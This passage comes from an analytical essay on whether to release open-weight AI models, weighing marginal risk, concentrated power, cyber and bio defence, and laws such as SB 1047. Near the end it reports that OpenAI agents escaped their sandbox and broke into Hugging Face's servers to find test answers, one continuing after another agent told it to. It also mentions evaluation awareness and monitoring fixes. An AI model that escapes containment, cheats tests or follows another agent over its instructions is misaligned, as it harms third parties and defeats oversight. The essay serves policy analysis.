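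An old model can also become less dangerous over time. Companies fix the software flaws it can find, and newer models surpass its abilities, so a hacker in 2026 has little reason to use Llama 2. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also notes that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

### When an equal model is already public

A strong model can have a small Δ*p* if people can already download one that is just as strong. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026) describes OpenAI's pre-release testing of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting involved in dangerous biology. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within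 five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. On this measure, releasing gpt-oss-120b added little risk because the models people could already download were so good.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which defends open models, asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who has to look for it elsewhere. If three equally capable models are already on the internet, withholding a fourth protects almost nobody. This is a good argument that doesn't depend on the models being weak.

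When equally capable models are already public, releasing another adds less benefit (*V*) as well as less risk (Δ*p*). People who can download three good models don't gain much from a fourth. A developer overstates the case for release if it measures the added risk against today's world but the benefit against a world with no open models.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that having a good open model is worth $10 billion compared with having none, but each new version is worth only $1 billion more than the last. Each version also adds 0.05 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, an expected loss of $5 billion. A developer that weighs the full $10 billion against the $5 billion every time will keep publishing. After 20 versions, the benefits total $29 billion and the expected loss about $100 billion. If the developer had measured both benefit and risk against the previous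 version, it would have stopped after the first, because the second adds only $1 billion in benefits and $5 billion in expected loss.

A developer could also look only at the added risk and approve every release that adds little. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring added risk. The first is a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, and the second is a world that includes the riskiest models already available. AI companies are inconsistent about which one they use. Under the second, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that nobody may notice the increase. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to justify an open release by comparing it with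 the developer's previous one. The *International AI Safety Report* proposes that companies or regulators first set a total level of risk they will tolerate, and then measure every release against it.

None of this helps to justify the first open release at a new level of capability, because no equal model is public yet. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with virus research. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds fairly little risk, but a laboratory that starts work on a new pathogen introduces a new danger. Similarly, the first company to openly release a model that can break into well-defended networks would give that ability to people who had no other way to get it. Every later company could then argue that its own release adds little risk because a similar model is already public.

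A reader's comment on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* uses invented numbers to show how unevenly companies can add to a shared risk. The example is about companies trying to build a superintelligence, but the same arithmetic applies to releases. Each company has an 80% chance of building one, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. With one company, the chance of disaster is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. A second company adds 14.4 percentage points. A third adds only 2.88, so it can truthfully say that it makes little difference, unlike the company that started the race.

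Open models usually follow closed ones, so a developer might argue that its release isn't the first at its level. How well this argument holds depends on what the public can do with the closed model. Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since users sometimes get around their safeguards. If anyone can do this to get help with an attack, an equally capable open model adds less risk. But OpenAI gives the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra only to a small group of testers, so an open model with those abilities would be the first that everyone else could use without restriction.

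It is also hard to show that two models are equal. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety policies in October 2025 took competitors' models into account in some way. They point out that companies often know too little about each other's models and safeguards to compare them. Two models with slightly different strengths may also do more harm together than either could alone, so even a model that is no stronger than its rivals can add some risk.

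### When an equal model is on its way

Supporters of a first release can argue that the weights will leak anyway, or that somebody else will soon publish an equal model. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, but people soon shared the weights on peer-to-peer networks. In mid-2026, US government evaluators put two leading Chinese open models about six to eight months behind the American frontier, according to the National Law Review.

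If an equal model will come out in six months anyway, publishing now adds only six months of both risk and benefit. If both accumulate at a steady rate, the developer should make the same decision as it would if no equal model were coming. But the risk may be greatest in the first few months, when defenders have had the least time to find and fix the flaws that the model can exploit. In that case, releasing six months earlier adds more risk than an average six months would.

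A leak may also do less damage than open release. A foreign government that steals the weights has a strong incentive to keep them to itself, while an open release also gives them to criminals.

Predictions about competitors can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two companies are each holding back a dangerous model, and each expects the other to publish within the year. If both conclude that their own release would therefore add little risk, both publish. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The argument that a release adds little risk is much stronger when an equally capable model is already online, because it no longer depends on a prediction.

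### What to do when nobody knows the probability

A critic could object that this arithmetic is misleading because nobody knows Δ*p*. Ana's 0.001% and Ben's 1% are guesses, and multiplying a guess by $10 trillion only makes it look scientific. Anyone can justify forbidding a release by choosing a large enough *L*, or allowing it by choosing a small enough Δ*p*. Williams and colleagues agree that the total risk from a model is hard to quantify, since catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them.

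The objection is right that the inputs are guesses, but a developer still has to choose whether to publish, even without writing down a number. With the example's *V* and *L*, a developer that publishes is implicitly assuming that Δ*p* is below 0.1%, and one that withholds the model for safety reasons is assuming that it is above. The break-even figure shows how confident each has to be, so others can ask what evidence supports that confidence.

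For some risks, people can also use evidence instead of guessing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to break a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one, first without language models and then with them, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement. Suppose ten groups a year try a certain attack, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.03%. Then Δ*p* is about 10 × 0.02% = 0.2% a year, twice the break-even figure. These numbers are also invented, but police records could help estimate the number of attempts, and trials of how much models help attackers could help estimate the chances of success.

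This works much less well for loss of control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that such scenarios have no baseline without AI, and there are no past takeovers to count. Estimates of that risk, including Ng's one in ten million, rest mostly on judgement.

Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait, because a developer can still publish later but can't undo a release. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a model adds no risk of catastrophe and a 5% chance that it adds a 1% risk. On average, Δ*p* is 0.05%, which is below the break-even figure, so publishing at once has an expected gain of $10 billion − $5 billion = $5 billion. Suppose also that six months of testing would show which case is true, and that the delay would cost $1 billion in lost benefits. If the developer tests first and publishes only if the model adds no risk, the expected gain is 0.95 × $9 billion = $8.55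 billion.

In this example, testing first is better if the delay costs less than about $4.7 billion. It would be no better if the tests could not distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. Tse and colleagues warn that testing has become harder because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

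## Arguments for open release that accept powerful models

Several people who defend open weights think that AI is already dangerous or soon will be. If any of their arguments works, the case for open models does not depend on the models staying weak. But each argument depends on some other premise, which must hold for models much stronger than today's.

### Accidents and leaks inside the labs

Salvatore Sanfilippo, an Italian programmer who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, wrote in July 2026 that AI may be very dangerous in the near future and could even cause human extinction. Yet he considers open-weight models the mildest of its risks, for three reasons:

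- The first serious accident will very likely happen inside a leading AI company, while its staff are testing a new model or when somebody with access makes a mistake.
- A closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so a single person with access and bad intentions can leak it. Everyone is then as exposed as if the company had published it.
- Developers release open models after testing them, and after similarly capable closed models have been available for some time.

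The attack on Hugging Face, which came out of OpenAI's testing, fits his prediction about accidents. But companies have their strongest models before anyone else does, so the first accident would probably happen at one of them even if open release went on to cause most of the harm. The attack is therefore weak evidence about the risk of open release.

The mildest risk can still be large. If accidents in labs carried a 5% chance of catastrophe and a release added 1%, the release would be the milder risk, but it would still be ten times the break-even figure in Ana and Ben's example.

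The argument about leaks is stronger. If a closed model's weights are likely to leak, withholding them gives up most of the benefits of release and prevents little of the harm. Let *q* be the probability of a leak. Publishing the weights adds only 1 − *q* of the risk, because the rest exists anyway. If *q* is 10%, keeping the weights private prevents 90% of the risk, but if *q* is 90%, it prevents only 10%. A leak also brings fewer benefits than a release, because criminals will use stolen weights but legitimate users such as hospitals won't.

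Sanfilippo doesn't estimate *q*, and not every thief would share the weights. He also wants much better security inside AI companies, which would lower *q* and make leaks less of a reason to publish.

Sanfilippo's point about testing depends on what the tests cover. Selling a similar closed model for months shows what people can do with it while its safeguards are on. If the developer blocks hacking requests, ordinary customers learn little about how well the model can hack, but users of an open model can remove the safeguards. Sanfilippo doesn't think a company should be the only judge of whether its model is safe enough. He proposes a joint safety organisation of international experts, recognised by the governments of countries with leading AI companies. Until such an organisation exists, he is describing what careful developers do, and careless ones can still release their models.

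### Concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, thinks the case for openness gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Howard wrote that if AI progress hits a limit, such rules would be unnecessary but tolerable. He therefore based his argument on the other possibility, that AI becomes the most powerful technology in history.

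He starts from the claim that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than they could for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore let the public use only a restricted service, not the model itself. People inside the company still have the full model and can do far more with it than customers can with the service, including building a better model, so their lead grows.

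Everyone who wants money or power then has a strong reason to get the weights, by bribery, blackmail or theft if necessary. Others can train their own model for about $100 million, which Howard thought any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. The law-abiding public gets neither the weights nor a model of its own. Howard fears that the groups with full access could become more powerful than any state, and he points out that such differences in power have historically led to violence and the subjugation of whole societies.

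Howard's claims that weights are easy to steal and that power will stay concentrated can both be true if security is good enough to keep the weights from a school or a small business but not from an intelligence service or organised crime. That is roughly the division into "haves" and "have-nots" that he describes. The claims would conflict if anyone could easily steal the weights, because power would then spread.

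Many other people share the worry about power. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, warned in July 2026 about a few groups controlling AI, though Meta had just released Muse Spark as a closed model for security reasons (Il Foglio, *Zuckerberg vs Amodei*, 2026).

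Publishing weights removes only one cause of concentration. A company with 100,000 processors can run 12,500 copies of a model that needs eight, while a hospital with eight processors can run one. Howard himself lists Google's data, chips and data centres among the forces that favour large companies. The strongest models also remain closed, so the public gets models that are a few months older. These older models still limit how far a company can exploit its lead, because customers who dislike its prices or rules can switch to them.

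Wide access to closed models might provide some of the same protection. Howard proposed something like this in a 2026 post that the programmer Willison (2026) collected on his blog. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard did not want to slow down AI that improves itself, but he offered this as an easy way to do so and added that it would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. But a company or a government can withdraw access, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

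A harder problem for Howard is that spreading power protects people only if the many can stop the few. He expects most people to use powerful models to create and protect. Suppose 50 million people use a model and one in a million of them, or 50 people, wants to kill as many strangers as possible. The other 49,999,950 are a good defence if each attacker can do only limited damage before others respond, but not if any one attacker can start a pandemic.

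Howard answers that an AI that can find a way to do harm can also find the equipment that needs protecting. If somebody could make a dangerous virus with a benchtop DNA printer, people would have to secure all those printers. He admits this would be a big job, but says it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. He may well be right about that, but the printers have to be secured before somebody misuses one.

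At high levels of capability, Howard's argument depends on defence keeping pace with attack. His advice not to rush into regulation also rests on the claim that "we have time", for which he cites a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. His argument about power doesn't depend on that forecast, and it becomes more urgent if the forecast is wrong.

### Slow adoption and resilience

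In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor defend openness on different grounds. They expect AI to become far more advanced, but they compare it with electricity, which took about 40 years to raise productivity noticeably because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

They also think AI will spread slowly, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but in practice it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help predict sepsis that the doctor has already spotted. Even where the stakes are lower, people don't use AI much. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5–3.5% of working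 hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main point about misuse is that the model is the wrong place for defences. When someone asks for a persuasive email, the model can't distinguish marketing from phishing, which means tricking people into giving up their passwords. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would screen purchases of the materials. They call this approach resilience.

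They contrast it with nonproliferation, or limiting who can get powerful AI, which they consider brittle because the methods for building models are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. A country that relies on keeping models scarce will be unprepared when one leaks. It will also depend on a few models, so a single flaw can affect everybody, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

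Criminals can adopt AI quickly, though. A hospital must test a new tool, train its staff and satisfy regulators, while an extortion gang can download a model and start using it the same day. Slow adoption may even make misuse worse, because it holds back the defenders.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers can move fast. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they say that slow adoption supports their view of jobs, but their view of misuse rests on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They draw hope from fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long been far better than unaided humans at finding flaws, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a defensive tool. Narayanan and Kapoor don't promise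 a smooth transition. They recall that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

They also argue that restrictions can delay access to a capability by only a few months, since open models are only months behind closed ones. But the gap is that short partly because developers keep publishing strong models, so we can't use it to predict how long the gap would be if they stopped. A few months can also be valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that evaluations before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

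Their better reply is that stopping publication everywhere would require governments to license models, perhaps control what researchers may share, and get other countries to do the same. Nuclear inspectors can track enriched uranium, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI. They add that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This point is strong while the danger is speculative, but it would be much weaker if somebody clearly demonstrated the danger.

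The two authors acknowledge that open releases are among the measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. For now, they recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and preparing to change course. But changing course would affect only later models.

A critic of their view reaches similar policy conclusions from the opposite premise. *AI is not normal technology* argues that defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up, because AI is so unusual. But the critic also wants the United States and the West to keep control of AI's direction, which is hard to reconcile with letting anyone download the models.

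### Defenders' access to strong models

The claim that defenders need strong models is central to *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter dated 24 July. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI. Some signatories have an obvious interest in open release. Nvidia, for example, sells the processors people use to run downloaded models.

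The signatories acknowledge that open models carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

They had a recent example in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published eight days earlier. The company reported that it wanted to use AI to reconstruct an attack on its systems from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

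Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. The work took hours when it would usually have taken days, and neither the attacker's data nor the passwords and keys mentioned in the log left the company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

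The episode is good evidence that defenders benefit from an open model that can read attack code. It is weaker evidence that they need open models that can break into networks, because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse a log. Closed providers could also loosen their filters for security teams. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, wanted American models to have fewer limits on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble, and a company can do that without publishing weights. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

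Still, approving some users in advance would leave others out. The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, when it would probably have been hard to get special access approved. The Indian Express notes that security researchers had complained before about closed models refusing defensive work. Sanfilippo says that volunteers who maintain open-source software can't find all its security flaws unless they belong to some company's cyber programme. Meanwhile, he adds, attackers can get hold of the best closed models or train open ones further. This last point weakens his argument, since open release is what lets attackers do that training.

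Even if attackers and defenders have equally good models, timing can favour the attackers. Suppose a new open model can find a flaw in software that hospitals use, and attackers need two days to exploit it. The software's maker needs a week to write a fix, and the slowest hospitals take another 60 days to install it. Those hospitals are exposed for 65 days. If the maker had been able to use the model 90 days before its release, every hospital would have had the fix 23 days before attackers could download the model. Defenders need strong models, but in this example they are much safer if they get them before attackers do.

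The signatories also argue, like LeCun, that openness lets more people find and fix a model's faults. That has worked well for open-source software, where users want the latest fix and install it. But somebody who has downloaded a model to attack a hospital won't install a better safeguard. Openness still helps researchers improve the next model and protects honest users of the current one.

In October 2026, software makers disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), an advocate of open models, reconsiders his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and treats that month as when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. He finds some reassurance in reports that emergency response teams were overstretched, since this suggests people are working hard to repair the internet. We can't tell from the number of disclosures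 whether attackers or defenders are winning, because it rises both when defenders find flaws first and when attacks reveal them. A better measure would be how many flaws attackers exploited before victims could install a fix.

### Why biology may favour attackers

Amodei did not sign the letter. In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, he agreed that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. But he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology. He worried that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody quickly turn widely available materials into a virus that causes a pandemic, while defence would take years. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines, to show that defence is slow even in the best case.

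Defenses take longer to deploy in biology than in software. A software company can write a fix once and send it to a million computers overnight, but a vaccine has to go through development, trials and mass production, and then be injected into people one at a time. Even if attackers and defenders both work ten times faster at a computer, biological defenders still have to wait for factories and clinics.

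Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that attackers face slow steps too, because they must buy materials, get access to special equipment and acquire hands-on skill. Society can intervene at each step, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This is a good reply as long as attackers need something that a seller can refuse to supply. Amodei's scenario assumes materials that anyone can get, so screening would do little against it. The dispute is therefore largely about whether attackers need supplies that can be withheld, and whether they will continue to need them.

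Neither side has settled that. The trial with 153 novices suggests that laboratory work was still an obstacle for people using the models of mid-2025. But *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that leading developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern. Amodei fears that attackers have the advantage, and wants rigorous testing before release to find out whether they do.

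### What happens as models get stronger

The claim that defence will keep pace could hold in one field and fail in another. In hacking it might hold even for very strong models, provided defenders get the models early and organisations install fixes quickly. In biology it would fail once a model could guide an unskilled person past the last step that society can control. One such failure would make open release very dangerous, even if defence kept pace in every other field.

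The worry about concentrated power grows with capability, because controlling a stronger model gives a company or a government more power over everyone else. But the harm that one malicious user can do also grows. Howard's argument therefore still applies when models become dangerous, but it is no longer enough without a comparison of the two dangers. Someone could reasonably conclude that a permanent dictatorship is the greater danger, but they would still have to show that publishing weights makes it much less likely, given how much power comes from owning the hardware.

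Whether anyone can stop powerful AI from spreading depends less on what the models can do than on the cost of training, the supply of chips and the cooperation of governments. Amodei thinks chips are a bottleneck and China cannot build stronger models than the United States without American chips. Narayanan and Kapoor expect falling costs to make any restriction fail in the long run. Even if they are right, a delay becomes more valuable as models become more dangerous. A six-month delay achieves little if the model only writes spam, but it could matter a great deal with a more dangerous model if vaccine makers or software companies used the time to prepare.

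Testing models before release could work at any level of capability, but only if developers withhold the ones that fail. Anyone who relies on such testing to justify open release accepts that some models' weights should stay private.

Sanfilippo accepts a limit of this kind for biology. He thinks the greatest dangers are an AI escaping its makers' control and a few individuals causing an apocalypse, for instance with a virus. Open weights could make the second easier. He proposes that developers leave certain branches of science out of the training data once models become dangerous enough in fields like biology. Users could still paste in scientific papers, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and he thinks it would make poor use of a subject it had never properly learned.

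Filtering the training data would probably stop a novice who only knows how to ask questions. It would be less effective against a group that can collect the missing papers and train the model on them, or if models learned to handle much longer texts. Sanfilippo says open models are not yet capable enough to pose this kind of danger. For biology, then, he relies on models being weak today and on filtered training data later.

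## What rules on use can and cannot reach

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the law can no longer stop the release, but it can still punish people for what they do with the model. Ng and LeCun think the law should regulate how people use AI, whether the model is open or closed. How well such rules work depends on who causes the harm and when.

### Motors, blenders and emails

Ng expanded his comparison with electric motors in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024), a letter to his readers. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law held motor makers liable for the bombs, he argued, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, and people would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well. A regulator can work out how to make blenders safe by looking at them, and can ban certain weapons outright, but inspecting the motor helps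 with neither.

Ng took part of this argument from *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), which argues that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on how it is used, and that a person who means harm can leave out the context. The damage from a phishing email, for example, comes from a web page or attachment that the model is never given. Someone who wants to frighten people about vaccines can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading part himself. A model would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering to be certain of never helping a bioterrorist, because most of what a bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary biology.

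Narayanan and Kapoor limit the claim mainly to misuse, and they allow exceptions. For example, sexual images of children are harmful however people use them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to make them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts many of their points but objects that their title is too sweeping. Some safety measures work best in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, and somebody has to decide case by case.

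The argument is strongest when the model supplies one small piece of a plan. An agent that carries out a whole attack has much more information about what it is being used for. If it has broken into a hospital's network, copied the patient records and locked the originals, few innocent explanations remain. Hospitals do hire security firms to attack them, and a hired tester gives much the same instructions as a criminal, but an email has far more innocent uses.

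### SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that did what Ng objects to. SB 1047 put duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. The duties concerned "critical harm", which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the text in an online collection of AI laws, defines mainly by three examples:

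- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight, if its conduct would be a serious enough crime for a person

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release it. The developer also had to get an outside audit every year and report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to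 public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations.

LeCun, Ng and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill, as Fortune (2024) reported. Its duties started before training, so it regulated research and development, and LeCun had called such regulation counterproductive a year earlier. Ng objected mainly to the liability. He wrote in TIME that a developer can't guarantee what people will do with a model, just as a computer manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will use its machines to rob a bank. He also expected the unclear requirements to force companies to hire "armies of lawyers", which people who give software away can least afford. He preferred laws against particular abuses, such as a bill on fake pornography that the US Senate had just passed.

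Gary Marcus replied to the critics in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047* that people take this kind of liability for granted with cars, aeroplanes and medicine. This only partly answers Ng, because a carmaker is liable if the brakes fail but not if a bank robber escapes in the car.

The text of the bill is a better reply to Ng. It required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. The duty to shut a model down did not extend to copies in other people's hands. But the developer did have to consider what would happen if somebody removed the safeguards, and Ng concedes in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that there is no known way to stop people from doing this to an open model. So if a model could do great harm without its safeguards, the only careful choice might be to keep the weights private. Ng was right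 that the bill was hardest on open models. Developers of harmless ones would have faced paperwork and legal uncertainty, while developers of dangerous ones could have been barred from releasing them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might turn out just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions whether or not the model made important decisions or handled sensitive data.

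The second of these objections is Ng's argument for rules on use. The first is instead an argument for a different rule on models, one that would also cover small models, and evidence for it soon appeared. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took too little computing power to train for the bill to cover it.

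Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the veto left the state with the worse of two approaches, which was to let companies develop dangerous systems and then tell people what not to do with them. He thought there would be no way to enforce this on the users, let alone on the systems.

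### Three conditions

Whether Mowshowitz is right depends on the harm. A law that acts only on uses needs three things:

1. The harm arises in a use that a regulator can identify.
2. The law can find the user, and the threat of punishment affects what the user does.
3. The damage is small enough for somebody to repair it or pay for it afterwards.

Regulators can sometimes prevent injuries that can't be repaired by inspecting in advance, as they do with medical devices before any patient is treated with them. But they can only inspect users they know about.

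### A biased lending tool

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. The bank receives 5,000 applications from each of two groups with equally good repayment records. The model rejects 20% of one group (1,000 people) and 30% of the other (1,500 people).

Rules on use work well here, whether the bank downloaded the model or pays for a closed one. Lending is an easy use to identify, and the bank is easy to find and has a licence it could lose. A regulator can find the difference in the bank's records without knowing how the model works, and can order the bank to review all 1,500 rejections. Some applicants will have lost a house they wanted, and money won't fully make up for that, but most of the damage can be put right.

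The bias may come from the model itself, in which case every bank that uses the model will have the same problem. Even then, a rule on lending gives each bank a reason to demand a better model or switch to another.

Rules on use can be a heavy burden, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a bank or insurer could reasonably have to assess the risks of such a tool, but they think HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, went too far. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services, and it counted small choices on the way to a decision as decisions. A company that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because it affects who sees the ad. That burden falls on the ordinary businesses that open release is supposed to help, so LeCun and Ng can't assume that rules on use will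 always leave people freer than rules on models.

### An anonymous attacker

Suppose a gang downloads an open model, removes its safeguards and uses it to break into hospital computer systems and demand ransoms. This use is easy to describe and is already a crime, but the law is hard to enforce against the gang.

The threat of punishment deters someone who cares about money if the chance of punishment times its cost is greater than the gain. If a gang expects $1 million from an attack, and a conviction would cost its members the equivalent of $20 million, the chance of conviction has to be more than 5%. If the gang works from a country that won't hand over suspects, that chance is close to zero, and doubling the penalty hardly helps. Someone who wants to kill as many strangers as possible, and expects to die doing it, may not care about punishment.

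The gang would be easier to find if it used a closed model. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a company can review the hundreds of requests an account has made, which is much easier than judging each request as it comes in. They add that the risk of losing the account or going to prison might deter some attackers, although in 2024 developers had published little evidence on how well this worked. If the gang runs the model on its own machines, the developer has no account to review.

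One proposal would require anyone who hosts a model for others, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. That would help with the largest open models, because few criminals own the hardware to run a model like Kimi K3, so many would have to rent it. But a gang could rent from a company in another country, or run a smaller model on its own computers.

Compensation also fails. A man with $50,000 who causes $500 million of damage can pay for only 0.01% of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers, who profit from the good uses of AI, are morally obliged to bear some of the cost of the bad ones, but they say the law has no way to make them do so.

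Supporters of open models can reply that the law has the same trouble with kitchen knives. The police don't catch every murderer, some murderers don't fear prison, and nobody can compensate the dead, yet anyone can buy a knife. Society controls explosives but not kitchen knives because one person with a bomb can harm many more people than one person with a knife. So the reply is good as long as one attacker with a model can harm only a few people.

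### A model that acts before anyone uses it

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a third kind of case. In May and June 2026, OpenAI started training several research models that it didn't plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that many of the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but found ways around both restrictions. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise what it meant, and OpenAI kept testing how well the models could hack.

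On 11 July, agents taking one of these tests began to break into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff made the connection with Hugging Face the next day, and the company told the public on 21 July. The agents had obtained some private data and passwords, but the break-in did not affect OpenAI's customers.

The agents do not seem to have meant harm. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. According to OpenAI's records, some agents recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part. Another agent stopped because it reasoned that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, but continued when a different agent told it to.

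In Ng's terms, OpenAI's engineers were testing a technology, not an application. His supporters could answer that a test is also a use, and that OpenAI was the user. Authorities can certainly find OpenAI, and the damage in July was small enough to repair. But rules on use prohibit bad purposes, and OpenAI's purpose was good, since developers ought to find out how well their models can hack before releasing them. The rules that would have helped cover how a developer contains a model, who monitors it and who must stop the test, and they have to apply before there is a product.

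SB 1047 contained some rules of that kind, but they would not have fully fitted this case. Its restrictions on using a risky model exempted testing, which left the requirements for a way to shut the model down, a written protocol and a general duty of care. Its security rules were mostly about preventing theft rather than containing the model. The duty to report incidents covered models that acted without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Lawyers could have disputed whether what the team saw in May met that description.

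In *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, OpenAI says it now trains its leading models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and then to the public. It also has its strongest models try to escape, to find weak points. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alarm at a point about 30 minutes after the agents got out of their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

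A replay is an easy test because OpenAI built the new system knowing what had gone wrong. A second incident, in September, was a better test. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration mistake. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, then resumed training on 1 October with more safeguards, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*.

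### Hacking law and liability

Breaking into other people's computers is already illegal, but the main American hacking statute doesn't seem to cover what happened in July. It punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Nobody at OpenAI intended to access Hugging Face's servers, and a court can't convict a model.

Civil law fits better. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that developers already have a general legal duty to take reasonable care, so a victim can sue a company for carelessness without showing that it meant any harm. A company that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to prevent them.

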